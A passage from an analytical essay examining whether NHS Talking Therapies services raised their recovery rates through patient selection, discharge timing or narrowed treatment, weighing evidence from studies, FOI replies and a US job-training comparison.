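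Several areas never applied the rule, although it was formally mandatory from April 2018, as Wheeler and colleagues describe. The evidence comes from freedom of information responses by integrated care boards (ICBs), which took over from the earlier commissioners. According to NHS Bristol, North Somerset and South Gloucestershire ICB's *NHS Talking Therapies* (2025), it became clear in 2017 that the national data were not good or complete enough for the purpose. The policy became optional, and the Bristol area did not adopt it. NHS Greater Manchester's *NHS Talking Therapies service providers within a Clinical Commissioning Group region* (2025) states that commissioners in Manchester used the measures only for reporting.

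Two other replies are less informative. NHS North East and North Cumbria ICB (2025) found nothing on file to suggest that its areas had implemented the rule, and NHS Nottingham and Nottinghamshire ICB (2025) holds no information either way. The rule did not last. NHS England's *Developing the payment system for 2021/22* (2021) describes a "blended" payment for adult mental health from 2019/20, in which an outcome element was one option among several. Fixed budgets followed in the pandemic year.

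NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Paying for quality and outcomes* (2018) describes schemes in some places that did pay on outcomes. South Tees, in north-east England, paid the same price for every patient, however complex. If fewer than 50% recovered, it took back half that price for each recovery short of the target. At £100 per patient, the service in the example above would lose about £580 of its £10,000 with its first set of patients and about £4 with its second.

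The South Tees commissioner recognised this "perverse incentive" and checked each provider's mix of patients against a baseline. The recovery rate there rose from 37.7% in March 2015 to 54% in November 2017. The case study attributes the rise to good contract monitoring, but it gives no figures for the mix of patients, and the national rate was also rising over that period. The NHS trust in Humber, which from 2014 earned most for patients who recovered, reported a stable recovery rate of around 60% and rising referrals, so there is no obvious sign that it became more selective about patients.

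Wakefield's scheme counted everyone who entered treatment, and the recovery rate dropped significantly after the scheme began. The commissioner suspected that patients whom the service assessed and then referred on were being recorded as "not recovered". If so, the scheme was penalising the service for proper triage.

### Evidence that services turned patients away

Wheeler and colleagues show which patients services would have benefited from choosing, using records that predate the payment rule. There is much less evidence about whether services actually chose patients for their prospects of recovery, and these incentives alone do not establish that they did.

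Doctors have made the most direct accusations. Around the programme's tenth anniversary, Pulse, a magazine for family doctors (GPs), interviewed Linda Gask, an emerita professor of primary care psychiatry at the University of Manchester. Gask said that services trying to look good "use strict exclusion and inclusion criteria to restrict who they take on". She said they turned down people they considered unmotivated, and so had fewer missed appointments and better outcomes. The attendance figures from Wheeler and colleagues' service suggest that such a policy would have these effects.

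Rob Barnett, a GP in Liverpool, told the magazine that the local service looked for ways to avoid accepting patients and refused people already under an addiction service. The trust that ran it confirmed it excluded patients under another service, but said it did so to keep their care consistent.

This testimony comes from people who saw the refusals but not the discussions behind them. An overstretched service might tighten its criteria even without a recovery target, and there can be good clinical reasons not to run two treatments at once. The Liverpool policy could be triage or selection, depending on whether the addiction service also treated the patient's depression. The refusal may have done no harm if it did, but otherwise the patient went without that treatment.

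Service records show how many people did not go on to treatment but give little information about why. Of the 35,527 people in Stochl and colleagues' data, 6,717 (19%) either proved unsuitable after assessment or came only once, and the study does not separate the two groups. The study also had no outcome data for people the services did not admit, so it could not estimate how far admission decisions had affected its results. Bagri's national figure of 20% similarly combines unsuitable referrals with those that ended by mutual agreement.

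Many severe patients did get treatment. Griffiths and Griffiths (2015), in *Recovery and reliable change rates for patients scoring severe on depression, anxiety*, analysed 25,034 patients whom four services treated up to February 2012. At the start, 41% scored in the severe range for depression and 57% in the severe range for anxiety. Only 30% of those with severe depression scores got below the threshold for depression, and 34% of those with severe anxiety scores got below the one for anxiety. If these services were trying to avoid hard cases, they had little success. However, the data end when the programme was still well short of its target, and they can't rule out selection in later years.

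Choosing patients from richer areas would also raise the rate. Yet Nuffield Trust's *NHS Talking Therapies (IAPT) programme* (2023) reports that in January 2023, almost 12,000 more people completed treatment from the most deprived 30% of areas than from the least deprived 30%. Wholesale exclusion of patients from poorer areas is therefore unlikely, but the figure doesn't rule out some exclusion, since those areas have more people who need help.

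Differences in severity may account for much of the deprivation gap that Burke and colleagues found. Neither Wheeler and colleagues nor Stochl and colleagues found a significant effect of deprivation on recovery after adjusting for severity and other factors. But NHS England found one in an analysis of medication and recovery, so the question remains open.

People who are long-term sick recover less often once admitted, but none of these studies reports whether services also accept them less often.

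A proper test would record the starting scores of people whom services accepted and refused, follow both groups, and check whether services accepted milder cases as pressure to meet the target grew. None of the studies here does this. Wheeler and colleagues also searched a medical database for research on payment by results in mental health, but the schemes in the 13 articles they found paid for activity, not recovery.

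### Pressures in the other direction

Services also had strong reasons to accept patients, and the access target was probably the strongest. The government raised the target from the original 15% of people with anxiety or depression to 25%, or 1.5 million people a year, by 2020/21, and then to 1.9 million by 2023/24. Services fell 32% short of the 2020/21 figure, according to the Nuffield Trust. A manager that far behind has little reason to refuse anyone. In Wakefield, the commissioner could withhold up to 10% of the core payment if the service treated too few people, about as much as depended on outcomes.

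A patient with mild problems counts as much towards an access target as one with severe problems, probably needs fewer sessions and is more likely to recover. A service with both access and recovery targets would do best by recruiting more people with mild problems, which would change its mix of patients even if it turned no one away.

The ten payment measures gave particular groups some protection by rewarding services for seeing enough people over 65 and enough people from ethnic minorities. Older people tend to recover more often than the young, so rewarding services for seeing them probably reinforced the recovery target.

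Self-referral makes it harder to select patients at the point of entry. Barnett said that GPs in Liverpool had at one stage stopped bothering to refer patients because nothing would happen. Patients who can apply directly don't depend on a GP's expectations. Self-referral also does not seem to bring in easier cases. In Wheeler and colleagues' data, 40.7% of self-referred patients and 38.9% of GP-referred patients recovered, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. But the service still assesses applicants and can turn them away at that stage.

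Clinicians still have duties to their patients when a service has a target. *The IAPT Manual* (National Collaborating Centre for Mental Health, 2021) states that official guidance does not override their responsibility to make decisions appropriate to each patient. A therapist may find it hard to turn away a distressed person to raise the recovery rate. But written criteria can exclude that person before the two meet, so the therapist never faces the decision.

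Commissioners must consider equality under the Equality Act 2010, which covers characteristics such as age, race and disability. NHS Greater Manchester (2026) says it does so routinely when planning services, although it has not separately assessed access to talking therapies. Long-lasting depression can count as a disability, but a commissioner who checks access only by age and ethnicity could easily miss a service that was turning away its most severely depressed applicants.

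## Discharge timing: ending treatment when the score is low

After accepting a patient, a service can still affect whether that patient counts as recovered, because the outcome is the last available score and the service has a say in when treatment ends. Suppose a patient with low anxiety starts with a PHQ-9 score of 15, then scores 12, 9 and 13 in successive weeks. The patient counts as recovered if treatment ends after the score of 9, but not if it ends a week later. The therapist can usually see each score before deciding whether to offer another session.

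Optional stopping means ending measurement because the latest reading is favourable. The textbook case is a researcher who analyses the data after every few participants and stops as soon as the result looks significant. Each analysis may be correct, but the researcher has had many chances to get lucky and reports only the last analysis. A therapist can do something similar by ending treatment when a patient's score is low, without influencing any answers on the questionnaire.

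### Six chances to score below 10

Imagine a patient, Dana, whose depression is steady at a true PHQ-9 level of 11, just inside the clinical range. Her anxiety is low throughout. Each weekly reading equals her true level plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. Because scores are whole numbers, she scores 9 or less whenever the underlying value is below 9.5. The probability of that is about 0.227, or 23%, for any one reading. The chance that at least one of *n* independent readings falls below the threshold is

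1 − (1 − 0.227)<sup>*n*</sup>

which comes to about 79% for six readings. So if the service had fixed in advance which week would count, Dana would have had a 23% chance of "recovering". If it discharges her at the first low score, she has a 79% chance within six weeks, although her depression has not changed at all.

The 2-point error is an assumption, but it is consistent with the programme's 6-point margin for reliable change. With errors of that size, two readings from a patient whose condition hadn't changed would differ by 6 points or more only about one time in twenty.

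The assumption that the errors are independent matters more. The PHQ-9 asks about the past two weeks, so weekly readings overlap, and a good spell can last a month. If all six readings had the same error, Dana's chance would return to 23%, the same as with one reading. The real figure for someone like her is probably in between. The example also assumes she isn't getting better. A patient who is steadily improving would soon cross the threshold anyway, and prompt discharge would only bring the recorded recovery forward.

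The programme's other conditions make a lucky recovery less likely. The table shows Dana's chances if her anxiety is also slightly too high, and if she must show a reliable fall in her PHQ-9 score. In the anxiety case, her true GAD-7 level is 9, with errors the same size as those in her PHQ-9 score but independent of them. The reliable fall is measured from a first PHQ-9 score of 14, taken on an unusually bad day.

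| Weekly readings | PHQ-9 below 10, anxiety low throughout | PHQ-9 below 10 and GAD-7 below 8 in the same week | PHQ-9 at least 6 points below a first score of 14, anxiety low throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 5% | 11% |
| 2 | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 64% | 19% | 36% |
| 6 | 79% | 27% | 49% |

Both conditions reduce the chance of a false recovery, but choosing when to end treatment still makes one four or five times as likely. The anxiety condition would help less in practice, because a good week tends to lower both scores. How much the reliable-improvement condition helps depends on the first score. If Dana had started on 11, her chance of a false recovery over six weeks would have been about 2%.

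A patient who started on 15 or more gets no such protection, because any score below 10 is then a fall of at least 6 points. Someone who has really improved from 16 to 11 is in the same position as Dana in the first column, with a 79% chance of one reading below the threshold. If treatment ends on that reading, the improvement is counted as a reliable recovery. Starting scores around 16 are common. *An investigation of treatment return after psychological therapy for depression and anxiety* (Lorimer, Kellett and colleagues, 2023) reports an average starting PHQ-9 score of 16.2 among patients who began at caseness at a northern English service.

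### When an early ending is good care

Ending treatment before the planned sessions run out is often right. NHS England tells services to offer up to the number that NICE recommends, generally 12 to 20 for high-intensity therapy, but notes that many patients recover with fewer. It asks for regular reviews, partly to avoid "excessive doses of therapy". Treatment should continue if the patient has not recovered and is likely to benefit further.

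A therapist who follows this advice will tend to stop treatment when scores are low and continue when they are high. The last score will therefore make patients look somewhat better than they are, even at a service where nobody cares about the target. Patients who choose to leave after a good week add to the effect, though others leave after a bad one.

Sound practice allows treatment to continue after the first low score. NHS England wants patients to have learned enough to stay well and to have a plan for preventing relapse, and says this work may continue after they reach the recovery threshold. It also asks therapists to look beyond symptoms. A patient with a low PHQ-9 score may still struggle at work or at home and may need more sessions. A separate disability questionnaire would pick up these difficulties.

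Those extra sessions also largely solve the statistical problem. Suppose Dana scores 9 and her therapist books two more sessions on preventing relapse, after which treatment ends whatever she scores. Her score at the last session now counts instead of the 9, and the chance that it falls below 10 is back to 23%. The service has treated her better, but it has probably lost a recovery that it could have recorded by discharging her at once.

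Relying on general questionnaires can also lead a therapist to stop too soon in good faith. NHS England describes a trial of treatment for social anxiety disorder in which most patients had recovered on the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 by the middle of therapy. Their disability fell markedly, and most recovered on a scale designed for social anxiety, only after the full course. A therapist using only the two general scales could have discharged them halfway through.

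### What session numbers reveal

Discharging people at the first low score would tend to shorten courses, and courses are fairly short on average. The 2024/25 average was 8.4 sessions, a little below the nine or ten that NHS England considers best for a service as a whole. But that average combines guided self-help with full courses of therapy, and includes people who dropped out after two sessions.

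Short courses can also have a benign explanation. Patients tend to improve most at the beginning, so someone who is well after six sessions may not need twelve. *Differential effect of early response on outcomes in person-centered experiential therapy* (Ardern, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 72 trials with more than 7,000 patients, in which depression improved most during the first eight sessions of CBT.

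Their own data come from a trial at the talking-therapies service in Sheffield, which compared CBT with a form of counselling. To take part, patients had to score at least 12 on the PHQ-9 and have a diagnosis of moderate or severe depression. Of the 288 who stayed with their assigned therapy for at least five sessions, 14 had already fallen below the clinical range before the first session. A service that discharged people at their first low score would have discharged these patients almost immediately, but their therapists continued treatment. However, therapists in a trial have more reason than usual to deliver the whole treatment, so this is only weak evidence about ordinary practice.

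NHS England also reports that services with a higher average number of sessions get better outcomes. That seems to count against early discharge as a way of raising the rate. But every extra session also adds a reading. Dana's chance of a recorded recovery more than triples when she has six readings instead of one, even with no benefit from treatment. The better outcomes could come from more therapy, from more chances to stop on a low score, or from both, and there is no way to tell which from service averages.

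Managers also have a reason to want short courses apart from the recovery rate. Each discharge frees an appointment for someone on the waiting list, which helps the service meet its access target.

### Patients who come back

If services discharge people before they are well enough to cope, some of them are likely to need treatment again. Lorimer and colleagues followed 21,029 patients whose first recorded treatment at one service ended between January 2010 and July 2014. By June 2015, 13.7% had started another course there. A further 13.1% had been referred again but had not started treatment.

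Early discharge to raise the recovery rate cannot explain most of these returns. Of the patients who came back, 58.0% were above a clinical threshold when their first treatment ended, so the service gained no recoveries by discharging them. Another 32.0% had recovered and then relapsed, returning above a threshold with a reliable rise in score. Returning patients also averaged slightly more sessions in their first treatment than the others (7.6 compared with 7.2), while premature discharge would suggest fewer.

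Comparing average session numbers is a crude test, because each average combines people who recovered quickly with people who gave up. Lorimer and colleagues had only the first and last scores, so they could not tell whether a recovered patient had been below the threshold for one week or for six. The service's recovery rate was 42.8%, the same as the national rate at the time and well short of the 50% target, so if staff were timing discharges to reach the target, the practice was not very effective.

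The size of the relapses is another clue. If the service had discharged Dana on a lucky 9, her score would soon have returned to 11, and a 2-point rise is too small to count as reliable. In the study, about nine in ten of the recovered patients who returned showed a reliable rise, so most had become clearly worse since discharge. But this evidence is also biased, because people seek help when they feel particularly bad, and someone who had only drifted back to 11 might never have contacted the service.

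Recovery only weakly predicted who would return for treatment. The study's figures imply that about 13% of patients who recovered came back, compared with about 15% of those who started at caseness and did not recover. Some of those who did not recover may have lost faith in the service or gone elsewhere, which would have narrowed the gap.

Relapse also doesn't lower the recovery rate already recorded. The rate counts courses of treatment, so a patient who recovers, relapses and recovers again contributes two recoveries. In Lorimer and colleagues' data, 415 patients did this, or 18.9% of those who had completed two treatments and started both at caseness. Another 47.5% recovered neither time. Lorimer and colleagues point out that coming back can be a good sign, because a patient who has learned to ask for help early may avoid a worse episode. But repeat treatment took up 14.5% of the service's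 sessions, and recovery rates were lower in second and third treatments than in first ones.

Further referrals were more common in Norfolk and Waveney. Burke and colleagues traced 2,007 patients who had recovered in 2019/20 and 1,586 who had not. By the end of March 2023, 39.4% of the recovered patients and 53.1% of the others had been referred again. These figures are higher than Lorimer and colleagues' partly because they include referrals that did not lead to treatment and referrals to specialist mental health services. Burke and colleagues did not know whether a new referral was for the same problem. The 39.4% would include a man who was discharged appropriately after recovering from panic attacks in 2019, then referred for depression after a bereavement in 2022.

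Regular measurement after discharge would catch relapses that never lead to a referral. Burke and colleagues cite a study of low-intensity CBT by Ali and colleagues, who used monthly scores and found that 53.1% of recovered patients relapsed within a year. Monthly scores can exaggerate relapse, just as weekly scores can exaggerate recovery, because each reading is another chance to cross the threshold. To guard against this, Ali and colleagues used a 5-point margin for reliable change.

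Services rarely check whether patients stay well after treatment. In *Improving access to psychological therapy*, their evaluation of the Doncaster and Newham pilots, Clark, Layard and colleagues (2009) noted that neither site routinely followed patients up. A special follow-up 4 to 12 months after treatment found that most of the gains had lasted, though patients had slipped back modestly. They recommended a routine check after three to six months, with extra sessions for anyone who was getting worse. But only 1.9% of patients who finished treatment between April and September 2021 had a follow-up appointment, according to NHS figures cited by Lorimer and colleagues.

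### Symptoms that remain at discharge

A patient can finish treatment with a PHQ-9 score of 9, and so count as recovered from depression, while all nine problems still bother them on several days a fortnight. The 2018 review *Risk factors for relapse and recurrence of depression in adults* found strong evidence that remaining symptoms predict relapse. It draws on five earlier reviews, covering 116 studies and 14,486 patients.

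In one study cited in the 2010 review *The Impact of Residual Symptoms in Major Depression*, 76% of patients with remaining symptoms relapsed within ten months, compared with 25% of those without symptoms. In *Durability of treatment effects following internet‐delivered cognitive behavioural therapy*, a study of patients in routine care, recovered patients who still had some anxiety were also more likely to relapse over the next nine months.

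So a patient who leaves on 9 is probably at greater risk than one who leaves on 3. But a few more sessions might not have removed the difference. Remaining symptoms may indicate a more persistent illness that would have returned anyway, and these studies did not randomly assign patients to stop at the threshold or continue. They still give a clinical reason to be wary of stopping there, apart from any effect on the statistics.

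### How to detect it in the scores

The distribution of final scores would be a more direct test. Services that stop at the first low reading should have a cluster of final scores just under the threshold. If a service discharged many patients like Dana at their first low reading, about half of them would finish on 9, and about four in five on 8 or 9. An analyst could compare the number of patients finishing on 9 with the number finishing on 10, and check whether a similar difference appears in scores from sessions after which treatment continued.

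A cluster would not prove that anyone was manipulating the recovery rate, since conscientious therapists also tend to end treatment after low scores. Another score a few weeks after discharge would help to separate luck from recovery. If patients discharged on 9 averaged 11 by then, some of the apparent recovery was probably luck, although a few could have relapsed. It would also help to know whether the cluster grew when a service came under more pressure to meet its target. Lorimer and colleagues had their patients' final scores, but they set out to study returns to treatment, not the timing of discharge.

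### American job centres that chose when to count people

Economists have directly measured this kind of timing in another public programme. The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 funded more than 620 local centres in the United States to train disadvantaged people for work. Centres that met their performance standards received modest budget increases. The most important measure was the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre formally closed their case, and the centre had some choice over that day.

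Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke compared when trainees finished training with when centres closed their cases. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004) reports the full study, and Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe its results alongside the history of the rules. Under an earlier programme, centres could keep cases open indefinitely, and the Department of Labor found some still open two or three years after the trainee's last contact. The department therefore required centres to close a case after 90 days without training services.

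On average, centres closed the cases of trainees who had a job on the last day of training straight away, before the trainees could lose it. If a trainee was out of work, the centre waited until the person found a job or the 90 days ended. Courty and Marschke calculate that the employment rate would have been 20 percent lower on average if centres had had to report it on the day training ended.

Waiting might have been good for trainees, for example if staff used the time to help them find work. Courty and Marschke reject this explanation, partly because of how centres handled the open cases of unemployed trainees at the end of the financial year. A centre that was comfortably above its standard, or too far below it to catch up, tended to close these cases at once, since the failures would not change whether it won an award that year. A centre just above the standard had reason to hold them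 over until the next year. Trainees' needs are unlikely to have varied with the centre's results in this way.

The practice also seems to have done some harm. The centres that did it most had the smallest gains in trainees' earnings, which Courty and Marschke attribute to staff spending time managing closure dates instead of training. The link is only suggestive, because weak centres may have been more tempted to manipulate their figures.

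An English therapy service could delay bad results in a similar way. The recovery rate includes only referrals that have ended, so a patient who stopped attending with a high score does not count as a failure until the service closes the case. NHS England tells services to review any case with no activity for three months, and regional teams receive data on cases with no clinical contact for more than 90 days. NHS England cites patient safety and accurate data as its concerns, and does not accuse services of hiding failures. Waiting for a better result is harder in therapy than it was for the American centres, because a therapist generally has to provide another session to get another score, whereas the centres could wait at little cost for a trainee to find a job.

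From 1990, the Department of Labor switched to measuring employment and earnings over the three months after a case closed, which left centres less control over the result. When Courty and Marschke later surveyed managers by telephone, nine of the eleven who answered questions about the change said their staff had begun monitoring trainees until the three months were up. Some centres paid for childcare or transport, and staff pressed employers to keep trainees on until the third month. All the managers said they had no contact with trainees after the third month.

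## Treatment content: what services changed to raise the rate

A service can also raise its recovery rate in the way the government intended, by treating people better. Between 2012/13 and 2018/19, the national rate rose by about ten percentage points, and services changed a good deal about how they delivered therapy. Some of these changes probably helped patients. However, a therapist under pressure to lower scores may also spend less time on things that matter to patients but barely affect the scores.

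### Benefits that the two scales miss

Narrowing means losing work that helps patients but does not improve their PHQ-9 or GAD-7 scores. Neither questionnaire covers a patient's marriage, friendships or job, or what the patient hoped therapy would change.

A hypothetical patient, Ewan, became depressed after falling out with his brother. His therapist could spend all eight sessions on his sleep, his gloomy thoughts and his withdrawal from things he used to enjoy, and bring his PHQ-9 score down from 17 to 8. Or she could spend two of them helping him approach his brother, in which case the brothers would be speaking again but Ewan's score would be 10. Only the first outcome would count as a recovery, though Ewan might well prefer the second.

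The lower score reflects a real difference in symptoms and nobody has manipulated anything, so narrowing is harder to spot than choosing easier patients or discharging people after a good week. The two kinds of benefit also often go together. A man who is less depressed finds it easier to ring his brother, so he may lose nothing if treatment concentrates on symptoms.

Treatment could have improved and narrowed at the same time. To show narrowing, researchers would need to know how therapists used sessions before and after the pressure increased, and how patients fared in ways the two scales don't measure. They have studied both much less than recovery, so there is far more evidence about improvement than about narrowing.

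### What seven London services changed

*Improvement in IAPT outcomes over time* (Saunders, Cape and colleagues, 2020) analysed the records of 87,963 patients at seven London services from April 2012 to March 2019. All had started treatment at caseness and attended at least two sessions. Outcomes improved over the period both at these services and nationally, and the national recovery rate reached 52.1% in 2018/19.

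The average number of sessions dipped at first and then rose slightly. The average time between first and last sessions grew until 2014/15 and then fell, so patients were having more sessions in fewer weeks. They also missed fewer appointments without warning, although services cancelled more (0.39 per patient in 2018/19, up from 0.28 in 2012/13). Most strikingly, the share of patients with no "problem descriptor", the diagnostic code that services use to match a patient to a recommended treatment, fell from about 45% in 2012/13 to less than 10% by 2018/19.

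Clinical leads said some services had removed fixed limits on the number of sessions, especially for high-intensity therapy. Others saw patients in GP surgeries or by video, or sent reminders explaining how a missed appointment affects people still waiting. Managers emailed staff whose patients had no recorded problem, and one group of services had its software supplier add prompts to the patient record. Two services introduced "recovery consultations", in which a therapist and a line manager met every six months to compare patients who had recovered with those who had not, then agreed objectives such as training in a particular disorder or help with coding.

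Saunders and colleagues also compared individual patients, adjusting for starting severity, the service and the other features of treatment. Patients who had more sessions were more likely to recover, as were those who missed fewer. Among patients with the same number of sessions, those whose treatment took longer did worse, which suggests that holding sessions closer together helps.

### Better care or better records

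These are sensible ways to improve therapy, but the comparisons do not show how much of the rise they caused. Patients who are getting better find it easier to attend every week, while someone whose life is in crisis may miss appointments, take longer to finish and still score badly at the end. The number of sessions is also hard to interpret because it depends partly on when the patient and therapist decide to stop.

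Saunders and colleagues note that some services may automatically discharge patients who miss a set number of appointments. A stricter limit would lower the average number of missed appointments even if patients became no more reliable. If it removed people before their second session, it would also keep some patients who were unlikely to recover out of the recovery rate.

The fall in missing problem descriptors could be only a change in recording. A therapist in 2013 might have recognised a patient's panic disorder and treated it properly without entering the code. After adjustment, patients without a code were no less likely to recover than others, though still less likely to show reliable improvement. The fall in missing descriptors, though the most striking change of the seven years, may therefore have contributed little to the rise in recovery.

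Services also became more careful with the code for "mixed anxiety and depressive disorder", which is meant only for people whose symptoms are too mild for either diagnosis. They had been giving it to many patients who met the threshold for caseness, a practice that peaked in 2015/16 and fell below 3% of patients by the end of the period. Patients with this code had worse outcomes even after adjustment, perhaps because the vague label led to less focused treatment. But therapists may also have used it for people whose problems were hard to classify, and who would have done worse under any label.

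Recording a specific disorder can also change how the service measures the outcome. Once a therapist enters social anxiety disorder, for example, the service should use a social anxiety scale instead of the GAD-7. In the social anxiety treatment trial NHS England describes, patients recovered on the general scales well before they recovered on the specific one. Better coding may therefore have lowered the recorded recovery rate for some patients, even if it helped their therapists choose the right treatment.

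By the end of the period, patients had slightly milder depression when they started treatment, with an average PHQ-9 score of 15.2, down from 15.9 in 2012/13. If each point changes the odds of recovery by about 6%, as Stochl and colleagues found elsewhere, this 0.7-point drop would raise a 50% recovery rate by about one percentage point. Milder cases therefore probably explain only a small part of the improvement. Saunders and colleagues excluded people who came only once, so they could not tell whether services had become better or worse at keeping difficult cases in treatment.

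### Publishing every service's results

*Transparency about the outcomes of mental health services (IAPT approach)* (Clark, Canvin and colleagues, 2018) makes the strongest case that publishing outcomes has improved care. The programme has published results for each service since May 2012. In 2014/15, reliable recovery rates across 211 local services ranged from 17.6% to 64.6%, although all were supposed to offer the same treatments.

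Five features of how services were run helped predict their results. Reliable recovery was higher where services recorded a problem for more of their patients, gave more sessions on average, and gave a course of treatment to a larger share of people entering treatment. It was lower where people waited longer or missed more appointments. Some of the estimated effects are large. For example, the share of people entering treatment who received a course ranged from 19% to 91%, and moving from the lowest to the highest would raise the odds of reliable recovery by about a third, taking a service with an average rate of 43% to about 50%.

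Wealthy areas might have both reliable attendance and high recovery rates without one causing the other. Clark and colleagues therefore also looked at changes between 2014/15 and 2015/16. An area's wealth changes little in a year, so it is less likely to explain why a service's attendance and outcomes improve together. Services that improved on these features tended to get better results. Together with deprivation, the features explained 33% of the variation in changes to services' reliable improvement rates and 22% of the variation in changes to their reliable recovery rates.

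This is much better evidence than a comparison at a single point in time. Services that gave more people a course of treatment also did better, which counts against the idea that services got good figures by losing patients early. Average starting severity varied little between services and did not account for the findings.

When Clark and colleagues considered all the features together, only better problem recording and fewer missed appointments, apart from deprivation, clearly predicted a rise in reliable recovery, while an increase in the average number of sessions did not. However, a new manager might improve the records, follow up missed appointments and tighten the admission criteria in the same year. The first two changes would then seem to explain an improvement that partly came from the third.

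Every service in England had to publish its results, so the analysis has no comparison with services that kept theirs private. The public data let researchers find out what the better services had in common. It is plausible that managers used the figures to learn from one another, as Clark and colleagues hope, but the analysis does not test whether publication led them to do so.

### Treatments that follow the guidelines

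The type of treatment mattered too, at least for some patients. Gyani, Shafran and colleagues (2013), in *Enhancing Recovery Rates*, used records of 19,395 patients from the programme's first year to see whether people did better when they received what NICE recommends. NICE recommended both CBT and counselling for mild to moderate depression. For generalised anxiety disorder, in which people worry excessively about many different things, it recommended CBT but not counselling. The reliable recovery rates fit this advice fairly well:

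| Recorded problem | CBT | Counselling |
|---|---|---|
| Depressive episode | 40.0% | 38.3% |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 54.2% | 39.7% |
| Mixed anxiety and depressive disorder | 39.2% | 34.4% |

Services did not assign these patients to treatments at random. But if counsellors had received harder cases in general, their results should have been clearly worse for depression too. A selection effect would have to be specific to anxiety. That could have happened if, for example, services sent people to counselling when their worries stemmed from a bereavement or family trouble.

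Gyani and colleagues also compared guided self-help with "pure" self-help, in which patients work through the materials without a practitioner's support. Among patients with generalised anxiety disorder, 54.1% reliably recovered with guidance and 52.3% without it. But these figures cover only patients seen at least twice, and patients working alone were much more likely to be seen only once. If patients seen once are included and assumed not to have recovered, the rates fall to about 42% with guidance and 25% without it. A manager looking only at the official measure would have concluded that guidance made almost no difference, and might have cut it to save money.

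### CBT and counselling for depression

A larger comparison also found little difference between CBT and counselling for depression. *The comparative effectiveness and efficiency of cognitive behaviour therapy and generic counselling*, by Pybis, Saxon and colleagues, covers 33,243 patients discharged from 103 services between July and October 2012. Among those who started at or above the PHQ-9 threshold, 46.6% of CBT patients and 44.3% of counselling patients recovered with a reliable fall in their score. The type of therapy did not predict how far depression scores fell once the analysis adjusted for other factors. Moller and colleagues found similarly small differences in the national figures over several years.

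Pybis and colleagues found larger differences when they compared patients by number of sessions. Among patients who had only two, 34.9% recovered with counselling and 22.2% with CBT. Among those who had 18, 44.4% recovered with counselling and 62.2% with CBT. Counselling may work faster for some people, and CBT may do more for those who need longer. But it is just as possible that the people who stop after two sessions of counselling differ from those who stop after two of CBT. The 18-session comparison also includes few counselling patients.

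Services had chosen each patient's therapy, sometimes based on the patient's problem and sometimes on which therapist was free. More than a third of the patients had no recorded problem, and others had conditions such as panic disorder or PTSD, so the study compares people with depressive symptoms more than people diagnosed with depression. Pybis worked for the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, which had an interest in the result. The same could be said of Gyani and colleagues' paper, since Clark and the economist Richard Layard, who had campaigned for the programme, helped write it.

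Pybis and colleagues found that differences between services accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in patients' outcomes. Clark and colleagues' findings suggest that the way a service is run may explain a good part of the difference between services' average outcomes, but outcomes vary far more between patients within the same service. *Transforming the Effectiveness and Equity of a Psychological Therapy Service* (James, Saxon and Barkham, 2024) cites estimates of 5–7% for the effect of differences between therapists, so individual therapists may matter more than the service.

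### Did the target limit the choice of therapy?

Critics say the programme offers standardised therapy aimed at symptoms, with too little choice. Choice has been limited. In the national audit that Pybis and colleagues used, 69.3% of patients received CBT, 29.2% received counselling, and less than 2% received anything else. At the low-intensity level, all the guided self-help materials drew on CBT until researchers in Sheffield wrote an alternative for anxiety, according to ACAT's *CAT in NHS Talking Therapies Services*. The alternative uses cognitive analytic therapy, which ACAT promotes.

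CBT's dominance probably owes more to NICE's guidelines, and to the decision to train thousands of therapists in it, than to the recovery target. UKCP, a professional body for psychotherapists, objects in its *NICE anxiety guideline campaign* that NICE's guideline recommends only CBT and applied relaxation for anxiety. Services are supposed to follow such guidelines whatever their recovery rates. For depression, a manager who cared only about the target would have had no reason to favour CBT. Counselling patients averaged 7.5 sessions and CBT patients 8.9, so on Pybis and colleagues' figures each recovery took roughly 17 sessions of counselling or 19 of CBT.

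The target could still have narrowed what happens within a therapy. CBT leaves therapists plenty of room to choose what to work on, and a session's agenda may well start with the questionnaire the patient has just completed. None of these studies looked at whether therapists dropped other topics as a result. Scott complains that nobody checks whether therapists deliver the standard treatments at all, which is almost the opposite of the other critics' complaint.

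### Work, relationships and personal goals

*Access, accountability, and the proliferation of psychological therapy* (Pickersgill, 2019) draws on policy papers and interviews with officials and clinicians to trace how economic arguments shaped the programme. *The Depression Report* used the word "cost" 24 times in its 14 pages and put the number of people on benefits because of mental illness on the first page. Many mental health professionals disliked this way of describing distress. Although much of the case for the programme rested on getting people back to work, the recovery rate does not include employment.

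Some evidence links recovery to employment. Gyani and colleagues report that the number of people leaving welfare support rose along with the recovery rate in the programme's first three years, though more people were also using the programme. More recent research has found that treatment brings the greatest economic benefit in patients who reliably recover. So a service that concentrates on recovery probably does not worsen employment outcomes on average.

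It is harder to say this about relationships or personal goals. A couple may stop arguing, or someone may feel able to leave a bad marriage, without much change in either score. Services routinely ask about some of this through the Work and Social Adjustment Scale, which measures how far a problem interferes with daily life. Researchers could check whether daily functioning improved as much as symptoms while recovery rates were rising. If symptoms improved but functioning did not, that would suggest treatment had narrowed. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only recovery and reliable improvement, and that other outcomes important to patients may have changed.

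### Combining low- and high-intensity treatment

Services are still looking for better ways to organise treatment, and reliable recovery has become a standard measure of whether a new approach works. Under stepped care, patients who do not recover with guided self-help usually have to wait for a new therapist. *Blending low- and high-intensity cognitive–behavioural therapy in NHS Talking Therapies* (Thew, O’Reilly and colleagues, 2025) tested an alternative in which one therapist, trained in both low- and high-intensity therapy, switches between them as the patient needs. Ten therapists in four services treated 43 patients, chosen because they had complications such as a long-standing problem or a physical illness.

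The researchers compared 37 of them with similar patients who had received low-intensity and then high-intensity treatment. Blended treatment took about 11 sessions instead of 15 or 16 and finished 121 days sooner. The reliable recovery rate was 54.1% for blended treatment and 44.7% for the comparison group. This difference could easily be chance, because 20 of the 37 blended patients recovered and about 17 would have matched the comparison rate. More of the blended patients got reliably worse and fewer completed treatment, but these differences could also be chance.

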